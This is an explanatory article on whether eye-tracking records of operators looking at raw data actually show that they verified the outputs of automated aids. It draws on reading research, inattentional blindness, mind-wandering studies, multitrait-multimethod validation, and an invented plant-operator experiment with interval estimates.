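# Does looking mean checking? Testing gaze measures of verification against error detection, recall and think-aloud reports

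## What does a gaze measure of verification assume?

Eye tracking records where a person looks, when and for how long. Researchers who study how people work with automated aids, such as autopilots, alarm systems and diagnostic software, use it to judge whether someone has verified an aid's output, meaning checked it against information that does not come from the aid. This information is called raw data, and could be a gauge reading or a patient's blood test. If the recording shows that the person looked at the raw data, researchers often conclude that they checked the output.

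Suppose an operator supervises the cooling system of a chemical plant, and a diagnostic aid reports that coolant pump 2 has failed. The aid is wrong. The pump's flow gauge reads a normal 40 litres a minute, and a failed pump would move almost nothing. An eye tracker records that the operator looked at the gauge for 400 milliseconds. She then accepts the diagnosis and switches to the backup pump.

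The record shows that her eyes pointed at the gauge, within the tracker's margin of error, but not that she read the number or asked herself whether a failed pump could deliver 40 litres a minute. Her eyes may have rested there while she was already thinking about the backup. An operator who noticed the contradiction and overruled the aid could have looked at the gauge for the same 400 milliseconds. To infer that she checked the gauge, a researcher has to make assumptions about what the mind does while the eye is still. The best known of these come from research on reading.

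### From eye movements to a verification score

People see fine detail only near the point where they are looking. The fovea, the part of the retina that supports this sharp vision, covers little of the visual field, so people shift their eyes, typically several times a second, to bring new things onto it (Hessels, Nuthmann and colleagues, 2024, *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 1*). Each jump is a saccade, and the pause between two jumps, when the eye stays nearly still, is a fixation. Researchers generally treat fixations as the periods in which people take in what they see. In reading, fixations last about 200 to 250 milliseconds on average and saccades 20 to 80, according to *EMTeC*, a collection of eye-movement recordings. The operator's 400 milliseconds would be one long fixation or two short ones, which by the standard of reading gave her time to take in a two-digit number.

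The tracker records only a stream of gaze positions. To turn them into looks at a gauge, the researcher draws a border around the gauge on an image of the display and counts the fixations that land inside it. The region inside the border is called an area of interest, and the time gaze spends there is dwell time, which is reported per visit (as with the 400 milliseconds) or as a total for the task. *Regression analyses as a tool for studying reading processes* (Kliegl, Olson and Davidson, 1982) reports a tracker error of half a degree of visual angle or less at least 90 percent of the time, and rarely above one degree. At a viewing distance of 60 centimetres, one degree is about a centimetre, which on a crowded panel can be enough to assign a look to the neighbouring gauge.

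*Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* (Mumaw and Billman, 2023) surveys several further measures used in aviation research. Percent dwell time is the share of the task that pilots spend looking at each area, for example 30 percent on the primary flight display. This average does not show when each look occurred, which matters for studying checking because a glance at the flow gauge a minute before the aid reports a fault cannot be a response to the report. Researchers can therefore also count event-triggered fixations, which are looks that follow a particular change, or measure how long a person neglects an area between looks.

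Researchers use these measures to study two kinds of mistake. The operator at the plant made a commission error because she followed an automated recommendation that was wrong. She would have made an omission error if pump 2 had really failed, the aid had given no message, and she had not noticed. Gaze is easier to interpret for commission errors because the aid's message gives the researcher a time to start counting from and identifies the pump whose gauges are relevant. With an omission error there is no message, so the researcher has to decide how long after the fault a look still counts as monitoring for it.

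One way to condense the looks into a single score is to list the values that a person would need in order to confirm or reject the aid's claim, and to compute the share that the person inspected:

verification score = necessary values inspected ÷ all necessary values

Suppose a diagnosis of pump 2 calls for four values: flow, outlet pressure, motor current and tank level. The operator looked at all of them except motor current, so her score is 3 ÷ 4, or 75 percent. That score depends on the researcher's choices. If a look must last 500 milliseconds to count, her look at the flow gauge no longer counts and the score falls to 50 percent. The formula also gives every value the same weight. If an experimenter plants a false diagnosis that only the flow gauge contradicts, an operator who reads the other three values also scores 75 percent but has no chance of finding the error. In some experiments,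 people must click to open each value, and a log of clicks replaces the eye tracker. The log records which value a person had on the screen, but not what the person did with it.

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) describes trust as a latent variable, which researchers must infer because they cannot observe it. Verification is also latent, since people compare a value with a claim in their heads. A count of inspected values measures verification only to the extent that looking at a value coincides with comparing it with the claim.

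### Two assumptions about reading

The usual reason for thinking that looking and checking go together is a theory of reading that the psychologists Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter published in 1980. It rests on two assumptions. The eye-mind assumption is that the eye "remains fixated on a word as long as the word is being ..." (quoted in Staub, Wolf and Dillon, 2026, *Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected*). The immediacy assumption is that readers interpret each word as they meet it, without waiting for the words that follow, even at the risk of a wrong guess. For example, someone who reads "the old man the boats" takes "man" for a noun and has to go back. Kliegl and colleagues, who criticized the theory, stated both assumptions more strictly. In their version, readers process only the word they are looking at and complete all the processing they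 can before the eye leaves it.

Together, the assumptions let a researcher infer thinking time from looking time. If readers put off interpreting a word until the end of the sentence, the time they spent looking at it would be a poor measure of how hard it was. In *Real Reading Behavior*, Thibadeau, Just and Carpenter built this link into a computer model of reading that moves to the next word only when it has finished processing the current one. They had to make an exception for words such as "the" and "of", which readers often skip.

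Just and Carpenter's evidence came from 14 students who read short passages from news magazines. Properties of the words and the text, such as word frequency and number of syllables, accounted for 72 percent of the variance in the average time the students spent on each word. Kliegl and colleagues disputed what this figure meant. A skipped word enters the analysis with a processing time of zero, although readers can take in a short word without looking straight at it. A long word often receives a second fixation only because the first landed near its end. Kliegl also ran a simulation in which fixations fell on a text semi-randomly, with no understanding involved, and long words still received more looking time than short ones. The correlation between word length and looking time was 0.47 when he averaged two simulated readings and 0.77 when he averaged eight. Similarly, an operator whose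 eyes are merely wandering over a control panel will look at a large gauge in the middle of the display.

The experiments by Staub and colleagues bear more directly on the detection of errors. Participants read sentences such as "The editor of the magazines are reviewing the articles before publication", in which a singular subject has a plural verb, and judged after each one whether anything was wrong with it. When readers caught the error, their eye movements were markedly disrupted. On most trials, however, they accepted the faulty sentence and read it only very slightly more slowly than a correct one, a difference fully explained by the lower predictability of the verb. A missed agreement error can therefore leave almost the same gaze record as a correct sentence. Some of the processing involved in combining words also seems to have no effect on looking time, which is a problem for the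 eye-mind assumption even in reading, the task it was devised for.

### Comparing a gauge with a claim

Checking a diagnosis differs from reading a text. The words of a text come in a fixed order, and a reader needs nearly all of them. A practised operator can read the single value on a gauge in a fraction of a second. Comparing that value with a claim that is elsewhere on the display, or only in memory, is harder, and the eye-mind assumption does not cover this comparison. The operator could look at the flow gauge for exactly as long as she needs to process "40", as the assumption predicts, and never compare the number with anything.

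Four years before their theory of reading, Just and Carpenter (1976) studied a task closer to checking. In *The role of eye-fixation research in cognitive psychology*, they also made a more cautious assumption, that "under certain circumstances" people look at the thing to which the symbol in their current thoughts refers. In one experiment, participants judged whether a sentence was true of a picture, and the display showed only whichever one the participant was looking at. People took about 350 milliseconds longer to judge a negative sentence ("The plus is not North") than an affirmative one. They spent only 57 of those milliseconds looking at the sentence. Just and Carpenter attribute the remaining 293 to the comparison of sentence and picture.

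Most of the extra effort in this experiment came after the first reading of the sentence. If the sentence stands for the aid's message and the picture for the gauge, dwell time on the gauge would include both reading the value and comparing it with the message. A single figure such as 400 milliseconds does not show how much time each took.

Some comparisons do show up in eye-tracking data. Just and Carpenter also had people decide whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles. Participants looked back and forth between corresponding parts, switching one more time for every additional 50 degrees of rotation. An operator who looks from the message to the gauge and back may be comparing them in the same way. But "pump 2 has failed" is easy to remember, and she can check it against the gauge after one look at each, so the researcher can infer little from an absence of switching.

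People also look at things without reading anything from them. Just and Carpenter cite a study by Winikoff of a puzzle in which letters stand for digits (DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT). The solver tended to look at the letter whose value he was working out or trying to recall. His gaze followed his thoughts, as the assumption requires, but the value he wanted came from memory and was not on the page. Similarly, the operator might look at the flow gauge while she remembers what it showed ten minutes ago.

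Scanning a panel resembles visual search at least as much as it resembles reading, and in visual search people sometimes look away from an item before they have identified it. Hessels and colleagues describe an experiment by Hooge and Erkelens in which people looked for a circle among letter Cs. On 5 to 55 percent of trials, their eyes landed on the circle, moved to another item and then came back, apparently because they had left the circle before they finished identifying it. If the experiment had ended after the first look, the record would have shown them fixating on the target when they did not yet know it was the target.

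### The steps between a look and a decision

Mumaw and Billman name five stages at which a pilot's performance can break down: fixation, awareness, understanding, projection (working out what will happen next) and action. For the narrower task of checking an aid, the awareness stage needs to be split further, because a person can be aware of a value without comparing it with the aid's claim.

| Step | What it involves at the plant |
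|---|---|
| Fixating | The operator's eyes rest on the flow gauge. |
| Attending | Her attention is on the gauge and not on something else. |
| Encoding the value | She registers that the flow is 40 litres a minute. |
| Comparing | She sets that value against the claim that pump 2 has failed. |
| Understanding the conflict | She realises that a failed pump could not deliver this flow. |
| Acting | She rejects the diagnosis or looks into it further. |

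An eye tracker records the first step, where a person looks, and the plant's command log records the last, the commands they give. The steps in between have to be inferred, and a person can complete one step but fail at the next. For example, Mumaw and Billman point out that a pilot can look at a display while attending to a radio call. A pilot can also read an indication correctly without knowing what it implies.

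A wrong decision does not show that verification was missing, either. Suppose the operator read 40 on the gauge, saw that it did not fit the aid's diagnosis, and decided that the gauge must be stuck. She verified the diagnosis, because she compared it with the raw data, but she then wrongly trusted the aid over the gauge. A researcher who treats every commission error as a failure to check would misclassify her.

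Correct decisions are more informative, though how much more depends on the task. Mumaw and Billman suggest that an appropriate control action may be the gold standard, since a pilot who takes it has probably got through all the earlier stages. Their argument is strongest when the right action is one of many available. If an experiment lets people only accept or reject a diagnosis, someone tossing a coin will reject about half of the false ones.

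### A strong claim and a weak claim

Researchers can draw two different conclusions from gaze. The strong claim is that a look at the raw data shows that the person processed them. The weak claim is that a person who did not look at the data probably did not process them. Each claim is the converse of the other, so evidence for the weak claim does not support the strong one.

In an invented example, 60 of 100 operators look at the flow gauge, and 30 of those 60 take in its value. Of the 40 who never look, 2 pick up the value in their peripheral vision. The weak claim, that operators who don't look at the gauge don't process its value, is a good guide here because it is wrong for only 5 percent of those who didn't look. The strong claim, that operators who look at the gauge do process its value, is wrong for half of those who looked.

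Mumaw and Billman accept the weak claim with one reservation. Pilots can pick up some information through peripheral vision, especially movement, such as the rate at which the airspeed scale is changing or the larger gestures of the other pilot. Something similar happens in reading. *Decision-making in information seeking on texts* (2013) reports that during one fixation a reader can extract information from 3 to 4 characters to the left and 14 to 15 to the right, so readers may process a word before they look at it. How much peripheral vision matters for a gauge will depend on the gauge's design, since a large needle that drops to zero is easier to notice from the side than a change in a small digital readout. Memory is another exception. An operator who read the flow gauge just before the aid's message can check the message against what she remembers, and a researcher who counts only later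 looks will miss that check.

These exceptions are narrow enough to leave the weak claim useful, because it lets us read the verification score as an upper limit. Peripheral vision and memory aside, a person verified at most the share of values that they inspected. If the operator had inspected only one of the four necessary values, she very probably would not have checked the other three. If she had inspected all four, she might have checked them all, or she might have looked at them while thinking about the backup pump.

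## Why can people look at information without taking it in?

The plant operator could look at the flow gauge while thinking about the backup pump because people can shift attention without moving their eyes. Psychologists have studied this lapse in experiments, along with most of the failures that can occur in the later steps between looking and deciding.

### Attention that is somewhere else

*Cell Phone-Induced Failures of Visual Attention During Simulated Driving* (Strayer, Drews and Johnston, 2003) tested whether a phone call changes where drivers look or what they take in. Twenty students wore eye trackers while driving through a simulated suburb. For half of the route, they talked on a hands-free phone about a topic that interested them. They passed 15 billboards while talking and 15 while not, unaware that their memory would be tested. Afterwards, they saw these 30 billboards mixed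 with 15 new ones and said which had been on the route.

The call hardly changed how much the students looked at the billboards. They fixated 66 percent of them when only driving and 62 percent when also talking, and spent a similar time on them (about 1.1 and 1.0 seconds). But they later recognised 50 percent of the billboards they had fixated without the phone, and only 24 percent of those they had fixated during a call. The gap stayed almost the same when the researchers corrected for how long each student had looked at each billboard. Someone with only the gaze data would conclude that the students had inspected the billboards about equally well in both conditions.

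A driver who fails the memory test may have taken in the billboard and then forgotten it. To test for this, Strayer and colleagues asked 30 other students to follow a moving target with a joystick while words appeared on it for half a second each. Later, the students saw these words and new ones emerge slowly from behind a mask of dots, and named each word as soon as they could read it. People usually do this faster for words they have attended to before, even if they don't remember them. The students named words they had seen while off the phone 138 milliseconds faster than new words, and words they had seen during a phone call 76 milliseconds faster. The call therefore seems to have weakened their processing of the words without stopping it, although the difference between the two conditions was small.

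Forgetting is still a plausible explanation in other settings. *The ‘Saw but Forgot’ error* reports simulator experiments in which drivers pulling out at a junction failed to report 13 to 18 percent of approaching motorcycles. Their eye movements were much the same for the motorcycles they reported and the ones they didn't. But when they failed to report one, they had made more head movements and waited longer after first fixating it, which gave them more opportunity to forget. Similarly, an operator who reads 40 on the flow gauge could forget the number before comparing it with the diagnosis. She would complete the encoding step but fail at the comparison, whereas a driver absorbed in a phone call may fail at the attending step.

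### Objects that nobody is looking for

People can also attend closely to a scene and miss an object in it because they are looking for something else. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* describes its best-known demonstration, in which Simons and Chabris asked people to count the passes in a film of a basketball game. Most viewers counted accurately, but many did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the players.

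Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 experienced radiologists to search five chest CT scans for lung nodules, small spots that can be a sign of cancer. Each scan had 100 to 500 images and about ten nodules on average. In the last scan, a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule faded in and out over five images. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, 20 of the 24 radiologists did not report the gorilla, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it. Even if all four who noticed the gorilla had also looked directly at it, 12 of the 16 who looked would have missed it, so the strong claim that a look implies processing was wrong for at least three quarters of the radiologists who looked at the gorilla.

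The radiologists were searching the scan for small bright spots, and the gorilla was large and dark. Their failure therefore occurred at the attending step, because they attended to the place where the gorilla was but not to the gorilla itself. Expertise helped only to a limited extent, since just four radiologists noticed the gorilla, though none of the novices did.

Gorillas don't belong in lung scans, so missing one may be weak evidence about how people miss medical findings. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review, found five papers on the phenomenon in radiology, and some of the unexpected objects in them were clinically relevant, such as a large breast mass.

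Checking a diagnosis differs from the tasks in these studies because an operator who turns to the flow gauge after the aid reports a failed pump is looking for exactly what the gauge shows. Inattentional blindness is a greater danger when the aid has reported nothing and she is watching the panel for one kind of fault while another develops, so it should contribute more to omission errors than to commission errors.

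### Mind wandering

People can stop attending to a display even without a distraction such as a phone call. Reichle, Reineberg and Schooler (2010), in *Eye Movements During Mindless Reading*, had four students read all of Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility* at an eye tracker, in 12 to 15 one-hour sessions. The students pressed a key whenever they caught themselves "zoning out", defined as having no idea what they had just read because they had been thinking about something else. Every two to four minutes, a prompt also asked whether they were zoning out. They answered yes to about 9 percent of the prompts. On those occasions, their eyes had been moving over the text while they thought about something else, and they had not noticed until the prompt appeared.

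Some theories of reading reject the eye-mind assumption and hold that eye movements depend mainly on the limits of vision and of the eye muscles. In the experiment, fixations during mindless reading were longer on average than in normal reading and depended less on how long or how common a word was. This suggests that thought does influence the timing of fixations in normal reading. But readers kept fixating words while their minds wandered, so a fixation on a word does not guarantee that the reader is processing it. The differences were also averages over many fixations by only four people, so a researcher could not use them to decide whether a single 400-millisecond look at a gauge was attentive.

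Pilots' minds wander too. Casner and Schooler (2015) studied why pilots miss things they are supposed to monitor and forget routine callouts. Mumaw and Billman report that the study found pilots sometimes think about a family matter or a coming holiday while their eyes are on the instruments. The pilots seemed to have some control over this, and could suppress it when they expected monitoring to be important for a short period. An aid's message may have a similar effect. An operator who has just read that a pump has failed has a reason to concentrate, and her next look at the gauge is probably more attentive than her earlier routine ones.

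### Expected values and unneeded features

People who attend to a gauge can still misread it if they strongly expect a particular value. Mumaw and Billman mention the accident of Spanair flight 5022, in which a visual check before take-off did not reveal that the flaps were set wrongly. This accident is weak evidence for the mechanism because, without a gaze recording, nobody can tell whether the crew misread the setting or did not look at it. If expectation does work this way, it breaks the encoding step and would make a false diagnosis harder to detect. For example, an operator who is wrongly told "pump 2 has failed" would expect a low flow and might read 40 as 4.

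People may also take in only the feature they need for their task. Triesch, Ballard and colleagues (2003) tested this in *What you see is what you need* with 59 students who sorted bricks in virtual reality. The bricks were 8 or 10 centimetres tall. In one out of ten moves, the brick changed from one height to the other while the student was carrying it, usually during the saccade from the pick-up area to the conveyor belt. The experimenters did not mention these changes, but they said the software was new and asked the students to report anything unusual.

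The students followed one of three sorting rules, which made the height of a brick useful at different moments:

| When the height mattered | Students who never spontaneously reported a change |
|---|---|
| Never | 88 percent |
| Only when choosing which brick to pick up | 45 percent |
| When picking up and when putting down | 5 percent |

The students used their eyes in much the same way under all three rules. Those in the middle row had to judge the height of every brick they picked up, yet almost half of them never reported a change. Once they had chosen a brick, they had no further use for its height. Triesch and colleagues conclude that people extract information from what they fixate "just in time", when the next part of the task requires it. Students sometimes missed a change even though their eyes were following the brick as it changed.

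Triesch and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out another explanation, that the third rule was the most complicated and may have made people more alert to everything. The figures also depend on how the experimenters asked. In a questionnaire at the end, some students who had reported nothing said that they had noticed changes, and some of them added that they had thought the changes irrelevant. With these answers included, the share who noticed nothing was 53, 27 and 5 percent in the three groups. The order of the groups stayed the same, but the earlier reports had overstated how much the first two missed.

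It is also unclear at which step the students failed. They may have failed at encoding, either by not storing the brick's first height or by overwriting it with the second. Or they may have had both heights in mind and never compared them. An experiment described in *Failure to see money on a tree* suggests that people sometimes fail to match what they see with what they are looking for. Participants searched for a particular shape by moving the shapes in a pile on a screen. They often moved the target without recognising it, although they must have seen it well enough to move it. Usually they realised their mistake directly afterwards.

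The same could happen to an operator who copies the flow reading into a log every hour. She can write down 40 correctly without asking whether it fits the aid's diagnosis. Her written record would show that she had encoded the value, which an eye tracker could not show, but she would not have verified anything.

### Information picked up without a look

People sometimes process information they have not looked at, which complicates the weak claim that people who did not look at the data probably did not process them. Strayer and colleagues did not report how many billboards the drivers recognised without fixating them, but their averages allow a rough estimate. Without the phone, the students fixated about 10 of the 15 billboards and recognised half of those, or about 5. They recognised 6.9 in total, so they must also have recognised about 2 of the 5 they had not fixated. Guessing accounts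 for little of this, since they claimed to recognise only 8 percent of the new billboards.

A later experiment suggests the same thing. Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024), in *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, showed 27 drivers billboards with the logos of well-known brands. By the same calculation, people who were steering for themselves recognised about 2 of the 6 billboards they had not fixated.

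If these estimates are even roughly right, the weak claim was wrong for a third or more of the unfixated billboards, compared with 5 percent in the invented example of the 100 operators. Part of the difference probably comes from how Strayer and colleagues defined a fixation. They counted a billboard as fixated only if the eyes were on its centre for at least 100 milliseconds, so a short look or one at its edge did not count. Billboards are also large and designed for people driving past, so the weak claim should be wrong less often for a small digital readout. A researcher who relies on the claim can check this by asking people to read the gauge while looking at a point beside it.

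Peripheral vision can also make it hard to tell when someone first noticed a problem. Mumaw and Billman point out that a pilot who notices something meaningful in peripheral vision will often turn to look at it. The eye tracker records that look but not what prompted it, so the pilot seems to have noticed the problem later than they did.

### Do gaze and attention usually coincide?

Many of these experiments were designed to separate gaze from attention, using a distracting conversation, a hidden gorilla or an object that changed in mid-air. A defender of gaze measures can reply that the two mostly go together in ordinary activity. Tatler, Hayhoe and colleagues (2011) argue in *Eye guidance in natural vision* that people doing natural tasks look at the places that hold the information they need, and that these places change as the task progresses. They discuss a theory that people choose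 where to look based on what they stand to gain and how much uncertainty looking there will remove.

The brick sorters behaved as this account predicts. They typically fixated the brick they were about to pick up and, after lifting it, looked ahead to the conveyor belt to guide it down. This habit was so regular that the experimenters could use it to time the changes. The sorters were also more likely to notice a change if they were looking at the brick when it happened.

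The defence therefore has good support for the attending step. If a person needs an object for their next action and looks at it, they are probably attending to it. But they may not take in everything about it, as the unnoticed changes of height show. The defence is also weaker where nothing the person does next depends on what they see. An operator who controls the flow by hand needs the gauge reading to decide how far to open the valve. If an automatic controller sets the valve, she may look at the gauge because the procedure requires it every ten minutes, and on most days nothing will go wrong if she doesn't take in the reading.

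### Monitoring reliable automation

Supervising a reliable system has several features that make minds wander. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, review studies in which people's minds wandered between 24 and 60 percent of the time, and more often when a task was monotonous, easy, long or familiar. They describe a simulator study by Casner and Schooler in which pilots flew an approach to an airport and answered questions about what they were thinking. At higher levels of automation, when the system required no action from them, the pilots were more inclined to think about unrelated things than to plan the rest of the flight.

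Much of the evidence on automation, however, concerns a different change, in how often operators look. Gouraud and colleagues cite several studies in which operators looked at the raw data less often when they had an automated aid than when they did the work themselves. An eye tracker can detect this decrease. The remaining looks are harder to interpret, because a researcher needs to know whether operators process what they see less thoroughly than they would under manual control.

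Jalal Eddine and colleagues tested this with billboards and found the opposite. Participants drove manually for about ten minutes and spent another ten supervising a system that controlled speed and steering. They recognised about 70 percent of the billboards they had fixated with the system on, compared with 51 percent when they drove themselves. They also rated the drive with the system on as about half as mentally demanding. They apparently had more attention to spare for what they looked at because they had less to do.

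Two things limit what this implies for verification. With the automation on, drivers spent longer looking at each billboard they fixated, about 1.1 seconds in total compared with 0.8, which could explain much of the better recognition. More importantly, the billboards were irrelevant to supervising the car. The share of time that drivers looked at the road and mirrors fell from 65 to 42 percent, so at least some of the attention that automation freed went to the scenery. The experiment did not test how much drivers took in when they looked at the road, where a supervisor would have to notice the system making a mistake.

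## How can a study tell looking from processing?

A researcher could test what drivers take in when they look at the road by making the automation steer wrongly. An eye tracker would record where each driver looked, and the driver's reaction would show whether they noticed the mistake. Some drivers would probably look at the road and still not react, and the researcher would need further measures to explain those cases.

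### Measures that fail for different reasons

A single measurement usually has several possible explanations. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) compare relying on one measurement to looking into a distorted room with one eye from a fixed point. Rooms of many shapes could produce the same image on the retina, and a second viewpoint rules most of them out.

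An operator who looks at the flow gauge may be reading the value, thinking about the backup pump or remembering an earlier reading. Further evidence can rule out some of these explanations. If she can say afterwards that the gauge showed 40, she probably took in the value at some point. If the flow changed to 40 only after her previous look, she can't have remembered the value from that look.

Psychologists call this strategy converging operations, or converging measures. Proffitt and Bertenthal (1990), in *Converging operations revisited*, say its goal is to narrow down the alternative explanations for a behaviour by logic and experiment. They apply it to the perception of infants, who cannot say what they see. *Operationism again* summarises a historical account by Grace, in which mid-century psychologists believed that one measuring procedure was enough to define a concept. Grace dates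 the change from this view to the 1950s and emphasises a 1956 paper by Garner, Hake and Eriksen. Under the older view, a researcher could have defined checking as "looking at the gauge for at least 400 milliseconds", which would have ruled out asking whether people who looked that long had really checked.

Agreement between two measures is stronger evidence that they capture the same thing when their methods differ. Campbell and Fiske cite a 1937 study in which Anderson measured hunger and thirst in rats using an activity wheel and an obstruction box. On the wheel, hunger and thirst scores correlated at 0.87, about as strongly as repeated measurements of the same drive did (0.83 for hunger and 0.92 for thirst). But hunger scores from the wheel and the box correlated at only 0.48. The wheel scores apparently reflected something about the wheel, perhaps how readily a rat runs, as much as they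 reflected either drive. Campbell and Fiske call this method variance, and a researcher who had only the wheel could not have separated it from hunger.

In studies of checking, a recall probe (a question about what a display showed) and an interview after the task both depend on memory. If an operator took in the flow reading but then forgot it, both will suggest that she never took it in. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between a recall probe and an eye tracker.

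Campbell and Fiske also require measures of different things to differ, which they call discriminant validation. At the plant, a researcher could record looks at the flow gauge and the tank gauge, then ask each operator for both values. If operators read the gauges they look at, those who looked only at the flow gauge should know the flow better than the tank level. If they know both equally well, looking at a gauge may only be a sign of a conscientious operator who already knows the state of the whole plant.

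### A measure for each step

Mumaw and Billman propose pairing gaze with several other measures to find where a pilot's performance breaks down. Their proposal can be matched to the steps between fixating a value and acting on it:

| Measure | Step it tests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Eye tracking | Fixating | The person may be thinking about something else. |
| Question about a current value, with the display hidden | Encoding the value | The question may alert the person to that value. |
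| Question about a value after the task | Encoding the value | The person may have read it and forgotten it. |
| Request to call out unexpected readings | Comparing | The request tells people to make comparisons they might not have made. |
| Spontaneous or requested remarks | Encoding, comparing or understanding, depending on the remark | Silence does not show that the person noticed nothing. |
| Test of system knowledge | Whether the person could have understood the conflict | People may know a rule and not think of it during the task. |
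| Control action | Acting, and indirectly the earlier steps | The person may have acted by luck or out of habit. |
| Outcome for the aircraft or plant | Whether the action was adequate | The outcome may depend on events the person did not control. |

No measure in the table directly tests attending. Researchers have to infer it from later steps, because a person who can report a value must have attended to it at some point.

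Mumaw and Billman prefer questions that fit into the pilot's normal duties. An artificial question gives pilots a reason to monitor the display for the sake of the experiment. In a simulator, an air traffic controller could ask the crew for their airspeed, which tests encoding without revealing the test. Mumaw and Billman also suggest asking pilots to tell each other what they are aware of and why they are acting, as crews already do to some extent.

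They add outcomes to their list because some situations allow several correct actions, so it is easier to judge where the aircraft ended up. But outcomes and actions can lead to different judgments. *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*, by Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues, describes an example. The captain was working with the researchers and made scripted mistakes. In one, he asked the first officer to extend the flaps to setting 25 at about 190 knots, although the limit for that setting was 170. One first officer pointed out the problem and waited a few seconds, but then moved the lever slightly too early, and the aircraft briefly exceeded the limit. Judged by the outcome, this pilot failed, but Zaal and colleagues counted the pilot as successful because the remark and the delay showed that he or she had noticed the mistake, which is the right choice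 in a study of detection.

Campbell and Fiske wanted different methods to agree about one trait, whereas most of Mumaw and Billman's measures test successive steps. If an operator looks at the gauge and still accepts the false diagnosis, the two records do not contradict each other, and a recall probe can help locate the failure. If she reports 40, she encoded the value and failed at a later step.

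If she can't report the value, the researcher still doesn't know whether she failed to encode it or forgot it. Telling these apart requires a second measure of encoding, such as a recording in which she murmurs "forty" while looking at the gauge. The two measures may disagree, and Campbell and Fiske list three possible reasons: neither method is adequate, one of them measures something else, or what they are meant to measure is not a single thing. The third reason could apply to encoding, since people may recognise a value in a list when they could not have produced it unaided.

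### Looks and detections in an invented experiment

A study that records both gaze and error detection can start by noting whether each person looked at the value that contradicts the aid (L) and whether they detected the error (D). For the plant, L could be a fixation on the flow gauge after the aid's message and before the operator's decision, and D could be rejecting the diagnosis. Looks after detection should not count towards L, because someone who has already caught the error may look at the gauge again to make sure.

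A study's eye tracker limits how precisely the study can define L. Zaal and colleagues did not calibrate theirs for each pilot, so they could tell which display a pilot was looking at but not which part of it. The primary flight display shows airspeed, altitude and other values, so a pilot who read only the altitude would count as having looked at the display that shows airspeed.

In an invented experiment, 40 operators each receive one false diagnosis of pump 2:

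| | Detected the error (D) | Missed it (not D) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked at the flow gauge (L) | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| Did not look (not L) | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 21 | 19 | 40 |

The rows give the probability of detection for people who looked and for people who did not:

P(D given L) = 20 ÷ 32 = 62.5 percent

P(D given not L) = 1 ÷ 8 = 12.5 percent

The low rate among those who did not look supports the weak claim, that people who don't look at the data probably don't process them. The rate among those who looked is much higher, but more than a third of them missed the error. This doesn't yet refute the strong claim, that people who look do process the data, because some of the 12 may have read the gauge correctly and failed later.

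The columns answer a different question, which is how well looking works as an indicator of detection. Researchers use two terms from medical testing here. Sensitivity is the share of detectors whom the indicator picks out, and specificity is the share of non-detectors whom it correctly leaves out:

Sensitivity = P(L given D) = 20 ÷ 21 = 95 percent

Specificity = P(not L given not D) = 7 ÷ 19 = 37 percent

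Of the 21 people who detected the error, 20 had looked at the gauge, but so had 12 of the 19 who missed it. A paper that reported only the sensitivity would make gaze seem an excellent measure of checking. But if everyone looks, sensitivity is 100 percent and specificity is zero. Predicting detection from looking would be right for 27 of the 40 people, compared with 21 for predicting that everyone would detect the error.

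The difference between 62.5 and 12.5 percent does not show that looking caused the detections. Operators who distrust the aid, or know the plant well, may be more likely both to look and to spot a conflict. To test whether looking itself helps, an experimenter could randomly choose half the operators and require them to open the flow reading before they decide.

With so few people, the percentages are also uncertain. The textbook 95 percent interval for a proportion p among n people is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, show that this interval often contains the true value less than 95 percent of the time. When the true proportion is one half, the interval contains it 95.1 percent of the time with 17 people, 90.4 percent with 18 and 91.9 percent with 40. For the one detection among the eight operators who did not look,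 the formula gives −10 to 35 percent, although a proportion cannot be negative.

For samples of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a similar one called the Jeffreys interval. With z = 1.96, the limits of the Wilson interval are:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 20 out of 32, the interval runs from about 45 to 77 percent, so the share of people who detect the error when they look could plausibly be less than half or as high as three quarters. For 1 out of 8, it runs from 2 to 47 percent. The two intervals overlap slightly, but this does not mean that the rates could easily be equal. Fisher's exact test compares them directly. If looking and detection were unrelated, the probability of a difference at least this extreme would be about 2 percent.

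### Why did 12 people look and miss?

Suppose the researchers interview the 12 operators who looked at the gauge and accepted the false diagnosis. Seven misreport the flow. Three report 40 litres a minute but did not realise that this conflicted with a failed pump. Two say they noticed the conflict but decided the gauge was stuck.

Only the last two verified the diagnosis. Of the 32 people who looked, 25 (78 percent) encoded the value and 20 (62.5 percent) detected the error. If those 20 also compared the flow with the diagnosis, a total of 22 (69 percent) verified it.

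Designers could respond to each group differently. A larger readout might help the seven who misreported the value, if they had misread it. The three who saw no conflict may need to learn what a failed pump does to the flow, or to see the reading displayed beside the diagnosis. These changes would not help the two who thought the gauge was stuck. They need a way to test it, such as a second flow sensor.

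These numbers depend on how the researchers ask for the flow. If they offer several options, some people will choose the right one by guessing. Suppose a share q of people know the answer and everyone else guesses at random among k options. The share who answer correctly is then p = q + (1 − q)/k. Solving for q gives the usual correction for guessing:

q = (p − 1/k) ÷ (1 − 1/k)

Suppose the probe had four options. Among the 12 who looked and missed, 5 chose the right value, so p is 42 percent and q is 22 percent, or between two and three of the 12. The two who thought the gauge was stuck had evidently read it. Of the three who seemed to know the value without seeing the conflict, about two would be lucky guessers who belong with the seven who did not choose the right value. The researchers could avoid most lucky guesses by asking people to state the value without giving them options.

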